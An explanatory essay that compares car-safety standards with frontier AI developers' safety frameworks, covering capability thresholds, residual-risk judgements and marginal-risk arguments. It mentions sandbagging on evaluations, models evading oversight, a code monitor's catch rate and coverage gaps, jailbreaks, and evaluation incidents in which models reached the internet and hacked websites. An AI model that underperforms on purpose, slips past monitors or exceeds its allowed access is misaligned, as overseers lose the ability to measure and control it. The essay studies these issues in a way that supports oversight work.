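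In the standard's terms, the closure was the triggering condition and driving into it was the hazardous behaviour. The DMV acted on the behaviour without waiting for harm. If one incursion in 100 injured a worker, a regulator who relied on injury statistics would have to tolerate about 100 incursions for each recorded injury.

Three cars made the mistake at the Route 101 closure, so it was more than a temporary fault in one car, but the three cases do not count as independent failures.

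### How the release decisions came to be corrected

Each intervention changed a different part of the original decision. The freeway ban removed a type of road from the operational design domain, while the school-bus recall changed the software and left the cars in service. A correction needs its own evidence that it works, and NHTSA's query into whether the recall achieved anything came a year after the supposed fix.

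Neither the school-bus violations in Waymo's recall filing nor the incursions on Route 101 involved a collision, so mandatory crash reporting was not enough to expose them. The Austin school district documented more than 20 violations, and a driver filmed the Waymo trying to pass the highway patrol. People could report these failures because they could see what the cars were doing wrong. A failure that looked normal from outside the car might have lasted much longer.

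Crash reporting and regular minor harm made the injury statistics possible. Waymo's cars had 183 crashes with injuries, enough to measure a rate precisely while serious crashes remained rare. Many other crashes were trivial, and in 41% of the collisions between vehicles or with objects that Waymo reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Decades of police records supplied a human rate for comparison, though researchers still argue about how to adjust it.

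The rate of minor crashes only partly predicts the rate of deaths, however. Cars can become much better at avoiding minor collisions at junctions without improving as much at avoiding the rare crashes that kill pedestrians. Cruise, a competitor, ended driverless operations in October 2023, the month one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise had not published enough mileage data for outsiders to tell even whether its average crash rate was low.

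Cruise was able to stop, and Waymo was able to take its cars off freeways within two weeks of the Route 101 incident, because each company controlled its whole fleet. An AI developer can withdraw a model just as quickly if it runs only on the developer's own computers, but cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

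## How capability thresholds work in frontier safety frameworks

Waymo's 183 injury crashes made it possible to measure how often its cars hurt people. Developers of frontier models have no comparable count of biological attacks carried out with a model's help, and don't want to wait for one. OpenAI notes in its *Preparedness Framework* that safeguards may have to address "harms that have never been realized". Developers therefore test new models for abilities an attacker would need, and promise specific safeguards for models that have them.

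Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. OpenAI followed later that year and Google in May 2024. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counted 12 companies with such a policy by early 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, from April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, but Constantin reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), that a new version was on the way. OpenAI has a separate document for Californian and EU law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

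All three companies have a threshold for helping people with limited means or training to make biological weapons.

### Choosing the threat

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route from the model to the harm, and a way to measure the ability involved. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI judges that help with biological weapons meets all five criteria.

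The measurability criterion can exclude dangers just as serious as those it includes. OpenAI puts some of these, such as a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards, in "research categories", which have no High or Critical thresholds. Engineers who follow ISO 21448, by contrast, would list a hazardous behaviour whether or not they had a good test for it.

The companies' choices overlap but are not the same.

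| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds: known and novel weapons | High and Critical | Tracked and critical levels |
| Cyberattacks | None | High and Critical | Critical level |
| Automated AI research | One threshold | High and Critical | Two critical levels |
| Misalignment | One threshold | Exploratory tiers for loss of control | Tracked level |
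| Manipulation | None | Under study | Exploratory critical level |

Google's critical levels mark abilities that could lead to severe harm if the company did nothing about them. In 2026, Google added the tracked levels for harm that is significant but not severe.

The most striking difference is that Anthropic's scaling policy has no cyber threshold. Earlier versions kept cyber operations under assessment, and Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 dropped them without explanation. Anthropic can still restrict a model that is good at hacking, but no threshold requires it to.

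### Describing the ability

The next step is to describe what a model would have to be able to do. The three biological thresholds are similar but differ in whom the model helps and what that help is compared with.

| Company | Who gets the help | What the model helps them do | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Not stated |
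| OpenAI (High) | "Novices" with basic relevant training | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google (critical level) | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |

None of the companies gives a figure for how much help is enough to reach a threshold. Google's wording comes closest to a limit on risk because it refers to expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity, but it includes no number.

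The baseline matters because a model's help is measured relative to it. Suppose each generation of models raises a novice's chance of success by 20% compared with the previous one. No single release would look alarming next to its predecessor, but after ten generations the chance would be about six times as high. A fixed baseline such as 2021 captures this gradual increase. However, a model can then cross the threshold without adding anything to what a rival's public model already offers, which leads to arguments about marginal risk.

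OpenAI describes the capability threshold the same way in both of its frameworks, although the frameworks cover different amounts of harm. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. If OpenAI had derived the threshold from a limit on risk, as Koessler and colleagues proposed, lowering the minimum death toll by a factor of at least 20 would probably have changed the threshold.

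### Testing for it

Developers can't test the biological threshold directly, since that would mean asking novices to build a weapon. They use substitutes.

OpenAI starts with automated tests. Experts have written questions on five stages of the process, from the first idea to the release of an agent, including how to solve problems in the laboratory. OpenAI decides in advance what score on each test would suggest the model may have crossed the threshold. If the result is unclear, the company can order a "deep dive", which may include attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, tests by outside evaluators, or studies in a real laboratory.

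Google uses "early warning evaluations" and sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, in case a model reaches the level before the next full assessment. This margin has much the same purpose as a carmaker's safety factor, but it is harder to calculate. The first version of Anthropic's policy specified a buffer large enough that developers would have to scale a model up sixfold before it could reach the threshold. Anthropic dropped the number in 2024 because testing was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

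Google may also adjust an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the model still seems far from the critical level. A carmaker that changed the rules of a mileage test after seeing the result would invalidate the test. Adjusting an alert threshold does less damage because the alert only triggers a closer look, but a company that kept moving its thresholds would lose the benefit of having them.

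### Getting a model to show what it can do

A test score also depends on how hard testers work to get a model to show its full ability, which is called elicitation. A public model may refuse a question about weapons, but an attacker might get around the refusal or connect the model to better tools. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software available. If the company plans to release a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), its testers should also train the model further, as an attacker could.

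Even simple techniques can make a large difference to a model's test results. If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, somebody who makes 50 independent attempts and can recognise a correct answer will succeed 92% of the time. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy updates that some of its 2024 tests lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or having the model reason in writing before it answers. The company thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

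OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do in real use, because people keep finding better techniques. A developer could measure the score very precisely by using thousands of test questions, but a skilled user might still get far more out of the model a month later.

A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI plans either to find a technique that overcomes sandbagging or to assume a cautious upper limit for what the model can do.

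Google makes an exception for automated AI research. It doubts that anyone else will put much more effort into using its models for this than it does, so it can also look at how much the models have sped up its own work. This wouldn't work for biological weapons, because the people whose efforts matter there are outside the company.

### When nobody can rule it out

A model may score low only because testers did not elicit its full ability, or high because the test was easier than the real task. OpenAI says that some of its tests can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has.

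Anthropic (2026) ran into this problem with biology and calls it a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish.

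When it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, developers can treat it as crossed. Anthropic has applied the relevant safeguards in such cases as a precaution, and OpenAI says it has done the same even without direct evidence that a model had reached a new threshold. Google included this approach in its definition of the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, which a model reaches when Google "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control without further measures.

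Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold therefore involves judgement. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results together with other evidence. It can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for further investigation. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations.

In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model at that level can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. The company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Among other measures that month, it increased monitoring of models' written reasoning, as described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development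 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. According to Constantin, the new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing.

After more testing, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and announced this on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). The precaution was justified in this case. Nine months after activating its stricter safeguards for biology, Anthropic still did not know whether they were justified.

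This kind of caution protects the public but provides weak evidence. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it found that its own uncertainty weakened the case for action.

### What crossing the threshold requires

For the biological threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections it activated in May 2025. These protections include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Trusted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers and protects the model's weights against theft.

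OpenAI requires security controls and misuse safeguards that meet its "High" standard. The misuse safeguards must be in place before the company releases the model to outsiders, and the security controls also apply during development.

Before an external release, Google develops safeguards, tests how robust they are, and assesses the remaining risk. It also requires a safety case if the model has reached the critical level, but not if it has only reached the tracked level. For the critical level, Google recommends security level 2+, a strengthened version of the second of RAND's five levels, but it may decide that less security is adequate.

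A model that reaches none of Google's levels counts as acceptable without any of these steps. In this case the capability threshold does work as an acceptance criterion, because the safety argument is that the model isn't capable enough to pose a serious risk.

The higher thresholds are less well defined. At OpenAI's Critical level, the company must halt development until it has specified what safeguards would be sufficient, so the length of a halt depends on how quickly it can do that. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's public release, with stronger protections, on 3 September, less than four weeks after Axios reported the slowdown.

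Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covers models that could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for a wider range of uses. It recommends stronger protections for the industry as a whole, probably including security that can stop much stronger attackers from stealing model weights.

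### From a test score to a risk

A test score stands in for an ability, and the ability stands in for a risk. Both substitutions can go wrong.

A model's score on a set of written questions can't show how likely it is to help someone complete a dangerous project, because that also depends on the user's skills and what the project requires. Suppose a model gives correct advice 90% of the time, and a project has 20 steps that each need correct advice. If errors are independent and nobody notices them, the project will succeed 12% of the time. Raising the model's accuracy to 95% triples that to 36%. But if the user can recognise a mistake and ask once more at each step, the project will succeed 82% of the time even with the 90% model. If the project also needs manual skills that the user lacks, the chance of success may be close to zero however accurate the advice is.

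Even a perfect measure of a model's ability would leave out attackers, access and defences. If 1,000 people wanted to build such a weapon instead of ten, the risk from an unprotected model would be about a hundred times as high, but the test results would be the same.

Because the threshold includes none of these factors, the risk can change while the threshold stays the same. The test that triggers Google's assessment of remaining risk measures only the model. During the assessment, Google considers some of the missing factors: the scale of the release, what other public models can do, and how often people have attempted similar misuse.

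### A comparison with automotive integrity levels

The integrity levels in ISO 26262 also connect a class of hazard to a required amount of work. Engineers rate a hazard before applying any safety measures, and a higher level requires more rigorous development. Google likewise assesses a model without its safeguards and recommends a security level for each critical level. It recommends level 2+ for models that help with biological weapons, 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI development, and 4 for models that could replace any of its teams working on AI capabilities. In both systems, the level determines how much protection to apply but doesn't indicate how much risk will remain. Salem and colleagues made that criticism of the car standard, and it applies equally to the AI frameworks.

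The comparison is weaker in how each system sets its levels. Integrity levels partly reflect likelihood, because they depend on ratings of how often a dangerous situation arises and how easily people can control it. A hazard receives the top level, D, only if it has the worst rating on both of these and on severity. An AI capability threshold has no such ratings, so a model that could help a novice make a weapon would cross it even if an attack were easy to contain.

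Google's security levels come a little closer to the automotive approach. For models that can greatly assist cyberattacks, Google recommends no more than security level 2+, partly because automated defences and changes in society could limit the damage from a stolen model. This is a judgement about controllability, one of the three automotive ratings, but Google also considers how security measures could hinder innovation, which those ratings do not cover.

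Controllability also differs when someone intends harm. A car's driver and the people around it normally try to avoid a crash, and engineers can estimate how often they succeed, whereas a person misusing an AI system is trying to cause the harm.

Finally, ISO 26262 sets out what engineers have to do at all four of its integrity levels, and they usually know what a function is for before they build it. But AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, and OpenAI had not specified sufficient safeguards for its Critical level when it published version 2 of its framework.

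### Why developers chose capabilities

Capabilities are easier to test than the behaviour of future attackers, and some of the worst harms have no past cases to base a probability on. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis because the science of AI risk assessment is still developing.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how hard it is to avoid relying on capabilities. In it, OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But the tiers it publishes for this purpose describe what a model can do and contain no probabilities.

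Capability thresholds also let a company make promises about risks that don't exist yet. Anthropic designed its original policy around "if-then" commitments, which require certain safeguards if a model has a certain ability. People can agree to such a rule without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 10 and someone who puts it at 1 in 10,000 might both accept that a model able to help build a biological weapon needs a filter, though they would probably disagree about how good the filter has to be.

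### From fixed levels to arguments for safety

Anthropic's first policy grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. Version 2.2 still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025). Williams and Freund point out an exception in a footnote, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones.

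The move away from fixed rules began well before version 3. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance and instead required a positive case that a model was far enough from the thresholds. It also made its list of required safeguards less detailed. A model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help no longer triggered stricter safeguards automatically, because Anthropic had concluded that its original threshold was too low to justify them. That conclusion may well have been correct, but a company would also have an incentive to make this kind of change as its models approached the threshold.

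In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic still uses safety levels to describe its current protections, but for future models the policy sets out what a developer should be able to argue about the risk. Anthropic considers a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" because it can't predict which measures will work for models that don't exist yet.

Another reason was that Anthropic, which had put ASL-3 in place on its own, thought the higher levels might be impossible without help from governments and other companies. RAND describes its highest security level, which is meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible". According to Williams and Freund, the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so could have forced the company to pause.

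The threshold for automated AI research shows how difficult it is to set capability thresholds. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, in version 3.0, Anthropic dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic also dropped its promise to make a positive case for safety at the lower threshold.

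Anthropic has since revised the higher threshold twice. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. Doubling means two years of progress in one. For example, if models normally improved ninefold in a year, by a measure that combines computing power and better algorithms, they would have to improve 81-fold in a year. Automation that only kept progress from slowing down would not count. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

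Safety arguments can handle uncertainty better than a list of required controls can. For example, the misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims that a reader can dispute individually, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. However, it is easier to check whether a company has installed a control than whether its argument is sound. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and would prefer third parties to judge the arguments. Williams and Freund object that, for now, Anthropic largely evaluates its own work, since its policy requires external review only under narrow conditions.

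OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) similarly calls for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). Full safety cases are still a goal. OpenAI expects them to be harder to make rigorous than in aviation or nuclear power because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

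Carmakers went through a similar change when ISO 21448 supplemented the integrity levels with a written argument about residual risk. That argument must show that the risk meets an acceptance criterion, often a number. Anthropic recommends a "strong argument" that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, but defines neither term.

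## How AI developers judge the risk left after safeguards

Even after a developer adds a filter to a model that has crossed the biological threshold and tightens the security around its weights, some attackers may get past the filter. The developer then has to decide whether the remaining risk is small enough to release the model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have a formal step for this decision, but none of their frameworks sets a rate of harm above which the developer must not release the model.

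### Three acceptance decisions

Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI deploys a model only if the residual risk is "within acceptable levels", allowing for "appropriate safety margins". It considers the size and likelihood of the harm and whether the safeguards are proportionate. It then records why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that justification. If the risk is too high, OpenAI has to add safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" it, the same undefined standard as in its *Preparedness Framework*.

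OpenAI gives only one example of a margin, which is that it treats a model as past a capability threshold when it can't rule this out. This affects which safeguards the model gets, whereas BMW's safety factor lowers the amount of harm the finished system is allowed to cause.

Google asks whether its safeguards are proportionate to the expected impact of a model's risk, "balancing safety with innovation". Before releasing a model that could help with weapons, it must judge that safeguards have brought the remaining risk "to an acceptable level". It can use the model internally or develop it further without making that judgement. Google can also accept weaker security for a model's weights than it recommends, for example if its security matches what other companies apply to similar models, or if the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

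Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. For each danger, its staff assess the risk left after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the company's scaling policy, make the decision and then inform the board.

Anthropic has no common unit for risks and benefits, whereas a carmaker can compare the deaths its cars cause with the deaths they prevent. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that its work passed a "societal cost-benefit test" because it kept the company in a position to do useful things, such as developing safety practices that others can copy and advising policymakers. The company did not quantify these benefits or the risks. It expected the argument from benefits to matter more if the risks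 grew, and its policy, unlike ALARP, sets no upper limit on risk beyond which benefits stop counting.

The same reasoning can also count against a safeguard. As of February, Anthropic had not extended its strongest filters to everything that might help someone develop a novel weapon, and it worried that doing so would hold back life sciences research. It was unsure whether any way of making this risk very low would benefit society more than it harmed it.

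### What "low" means in a Risk Report

Anthropic says its Risk Reports "quantify risk", but their overall ratings are in words rather than numbers. The table compares the February ratings with those of August 2026, as given by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

| Danger | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
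| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Known weapons: very low but not negligible. Novel weapons: low, with substantial uncertainty | Low but not negligible |

thezvi knows of no strict definition of these words, and would be inclined to rate the risk from misalignment as medium. Without a definition, evidence can't settle which rating is right.

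The change in the misalignment rating shows another problem with describing risk in words. In April, Anthropic called the risk from its Mythos Preview model "very low, but higher than" that of earlier models. In August it raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). According to thezvi, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found this only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

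Anthropic has since attributed the new rating to "increased uncertainty" after such disclosures, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". The "low" rating therefore combines an estimate of the risk with an allowance for doubt. Engineers testing a car keep the two separate and can report, for example, a best estimate of one failure in a million hours with a confidence bound of one in 100,000. A reader of the Risk Report can't tell from the rating alone whether the models became more dangerous or Anthropic became less sure.

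The argument behind the rating has a structure that a car engineer would recognise. As thezvi sets it out, Anthropic adds up the risk from three kinds of misalignment:

risk = Σ P(misalignment) × expected harm × share of the harm not prevented

Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of misalignment: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear in a broad range of situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. It describes the probabilities in words, calling the second kind "very unlikely" to exist and "somewhat likely" to be caught before it causes a catastrophe. If "somewhat likely" means 60% and "very unlikely" means 1 in 1,000, the chance that such misalignment exists and Anthropic fails to catch it in time is 1 in 2,500. If "very unlikely" means 1 in 50, the chance is 1 in 125.

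The factors also share a weakness. Much of the argument relies on the claim that the models can't evade oversight without leaving traces, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

Some of the evidence for the last factor is numerical. In February, Anthropic reported that an AI supervisor checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands its models made for more than 90% of employees. In a pilot test, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks. With 10% coverage and that catch rate, it would flag a single harmful action about 9% of the time, and at least one of 30 independent harmful actions 94% of the time. The supervisor therefore protects much better against a model that has to try repeatedly than against one that needs to succeed only once.

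The August report does contain probabilities for novel biological weapons. thezvi reports that Anthropic gives each well-resourced group a 1–10% chance of trying to make a weapon much worse than COVID-19, each attempt a 1–10% chance of success, and a finished weapon a 5–20% chance of use per decade. Multiplied, these come to between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. The report's overall range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would fit about ten such groups.

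The top of that range is 400 times the bottom. Even so, thezvi thinks some of the inputs are too low, especially the chance of an accidental release. None of the figures thezvi reports shows how much of the risk Anthropic's own models add, which is needed to decide whether to release them.

The upper end, about 0.2% a year, is also far from negligible. Anthropic notes that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. A 0.2% chance would then mean tens of billions, and Anthropic expects that a novel weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19.

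Estimates of residual risk also depend on the safeguards being switched on. Filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on some contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people were involved. The problem had not been fixed when Anthropic published its February rating, and Anthropic now says the risk at that time was low rather than very low.

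Such a gap in coverage can matter more than the quality of the filter. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests but doesn't run on 2% of traffic. If attackers are spread evenly across traffic, about 3% of harmful requests will get through, three times the rate measured in a test of the filter alone. Contractors may be less likely than other users to want a weapon, but Anthropic mainly worries that there could be similar gaps it hasn't found.

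Outsiders have checked only parts of these reports. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, examined the February section on automated research with access to some unpublished material. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support the rating of "very low", which rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can request an outside review of any Risk Report. thezvi notes that the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

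### A numerical limit on answers

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has published numerical limits. Under its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, it could deploy a model that answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons in its tests. It also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise gives as true. A model that did so in 49% of cases would pass.

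Unlike "sufficiently minimized", these limits define what would count as a failure. Testers can also check the first with few questions. If a model refuses 59 questions in a row, the tester can be 95% confident that it answers fewer than 1 in 20 questions of that kind.

Translating this rate into risk is much harder. If the model has a 5% chance of answering any question each time it is asked, somebody who asks the same question 14 times has about an even chance of getting an answer. If it always answers the same 5% of questions, asking again doesn't help, and the risk depends on which questions those are. The rate also depends on the choice of test questions. A tester could halve it by adding an equal number of questions that the model always refuses.

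An attacker who knows a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that defeats the safeguards, may get answers nearly every time, and a test that doesn't include that jailbreak won't detect this. The answer rate also doesn't measure how many people ask, whether the answers are correct, or whether anyone could act on them. In the terms of ISO 21448, xAI has limited a hazardous behaviour without deriving the limit from an accepted rate of harm.

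Anthropic also uses numerical cut-offs, but for capabilities. In one trial, experts with PhD-level training used Claude Opus 4.6 to plan how to reconstruct a difficult virus. Anthropic had decided that an average of at least 1.8 critical failures per plan would count as evidence that the model was below the company's higher capability level, and the average was 5.6. This result helps show that the model lacked an ability, but it doesn't measure how well the safeguards work.

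### What the law requires

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter may proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, or set other criteria where tiers are unsuitable. They also need a safety margin that accounts for weak testing, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that fail.

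The code leaves the developer to decide what level of risk is acceptable, much as ISO 21448 leaves this to the carmaker. But European car regulations at least provide a benchmark, the competent and careful driver, and the code has no equivalent. METR (2025) based a template for company frameworks on the code, and its section on risk acceptance includes "similarly safe or safer models", so a developer can use one model as a reference for judging another.

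California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Anthropic (2026) recommended a definition in line with this one in its June proposal for wider legislation. OpenAI uses similar figures in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, but mentions only deaths.

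These figures define severity but, unlike the aviation limit, set no limit on frequency. If one model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing such an incident in a year and another had a 1 in a million chance, the law would not determine which was acceptable. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce these risks, but lets them decide whether to release a model.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier developers face mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, and that the government be able to block risky training. The power to block training would take the final decision away from the company that profits from the model. Officials would still have to decide how much risk justifies a block, and they would need evidence about a model that doesn't exist yet.

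### Marginal risk and positive risk balance

Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its systems' risks are "relatively lower" given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. Google uses the same idea when it decides whether to accept a model. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards.

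A positive risk balance is also a comparison, but it is stricter than a marginal analysis. It requires automated cars to cause less harm than human drivers do, while a marginal analysis can allow a model to add some harm. The baselines also differ. A carmaker using Google's reasoning could argue that its car was acceptable because a rival's equally dangerous car was already on the road.

Suppose five companies offer models that could help someone build a weapon, and an attacker who can't use one model will use another. The chance of an attack is 1% a year if none of the models is available and 5% if at least one is. Together, the models make an attack five times as likely, but each company can truthfully claim that its own model has a marginal risk of zero, because withdrawing only that model would leave the chance at 5%.

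The baseline can also get worse. When a company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, other companies' marginal risk falls, although their models are no safer. If they respond by weakening their own safeguards, total risk rises even though each decision looked acceptable. If the first company released its model's weights, the change to the baseline is permanent.

For this reason, Anthropic also assesses absolute risk. In February, it defined this as the risk if all developers had models and practices like its own. In the example, the absolute risk would be 5% a year, including four percentage points from AI, even though each company's marginal risk is zero. In its July policy, Anthropic uses the term somewhat differently, for the risk left after its own safeguards. It also commits to acknowledging when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if its marginal contribution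 is small.

If Anthropic finds that systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also discuss the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report.

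This is a real check because the chief executive can't approve such an argument alone. But the first condition depends on Anthropic's own judgement that the absolute risk is "high", a term it hasn't defined. In February the company rated every risk as low or very low, both for its own models and for an industry that behaved as it did, so it didn't need the marginal argument.

### Whether one developer's pause would help

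Anthropic now argues that keeping the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what competitors do could make the world less safe. In its view, if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advances, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The company says this situation has not yet arisen.

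The argument can work in principle. Suppose 300 would-be attackers are spread evenly across three models. The careful developer's safeguards let 1 in 100 attackers get useful help, and the other two developers' safeguards let through 10 in 100. In total, 21 attackers get help. If the careful developer withdraws its model and its attackers move to the other two, the total rises to 30.

But this example leaves out a leading developer's effect on its rivals. Anthropic acknowledges that others can train on its models' outputs or infer how to improve their own systems, and that its commercial success attracts investment to the industry. If Anthropic paused, its competitors might therefore slow down too. Anthropic thinks it is not obvious whether faster AI development raises or lowers risk overall, so it is unclear whether a pause would help.

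Every developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can use this argument. If they all do, none will pause, even if they would all prefer that everyone did. Anthropic tries to address this with commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model past its automated-research threshold, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument for their own models, it will delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies when several companies are close in capability and one has weak safeguards, which is when the temptation to rely on marginal risk is strongest.

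### Scoring the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%. Almost all of the frameworks lacked a quantitative risk tolerance.

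The scores come from researchers who work with SaferAI, a French non-profit that promotes quantitative risk management and develops risk models. Companies therefore score higher for following an approach that SaferAI already favours, and different criteria or weights would change the percentages. The finding that tolerances are missing is easier to verify, because anyone can check the frameworks for a number. The scores also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, and they measure what companies have written down, which could be better or worse than what the companies do.

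A company could improve its score by announcing that it will tolerate at most one catastrophe in 10,000 years. That limit would affect its decisions only if the company could also estimate how likely its model was to cause a catastrophe.

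## Putting numbers on catastrophic misuse

Other industries have many risk limits that an AI company could borrow. Estimating the risk from a model is harder, but several groups have recently tried, mostly for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

### Limits from other industries

Koessler and colleagues take their main precedents from aviation and nuclear power. The aviation limit of one in a billion flight-hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying, applies to a single type of failure. The British nuclear limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per plant-year apply to the risk to one person. None of these limits applies to the frequency of accidents that kill a thousand people.

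Regulators set separate limits for accidents that kill many people. A survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found limits for accidents with 1,000 deaths ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. Britain accepts 1 in a million for the transport of dangerous substances, while Switzerland treats even 1 in a billion as unacceptable for fixed installations and tunnels. An AI company could adopt either country's limit and claim to follow established practice.

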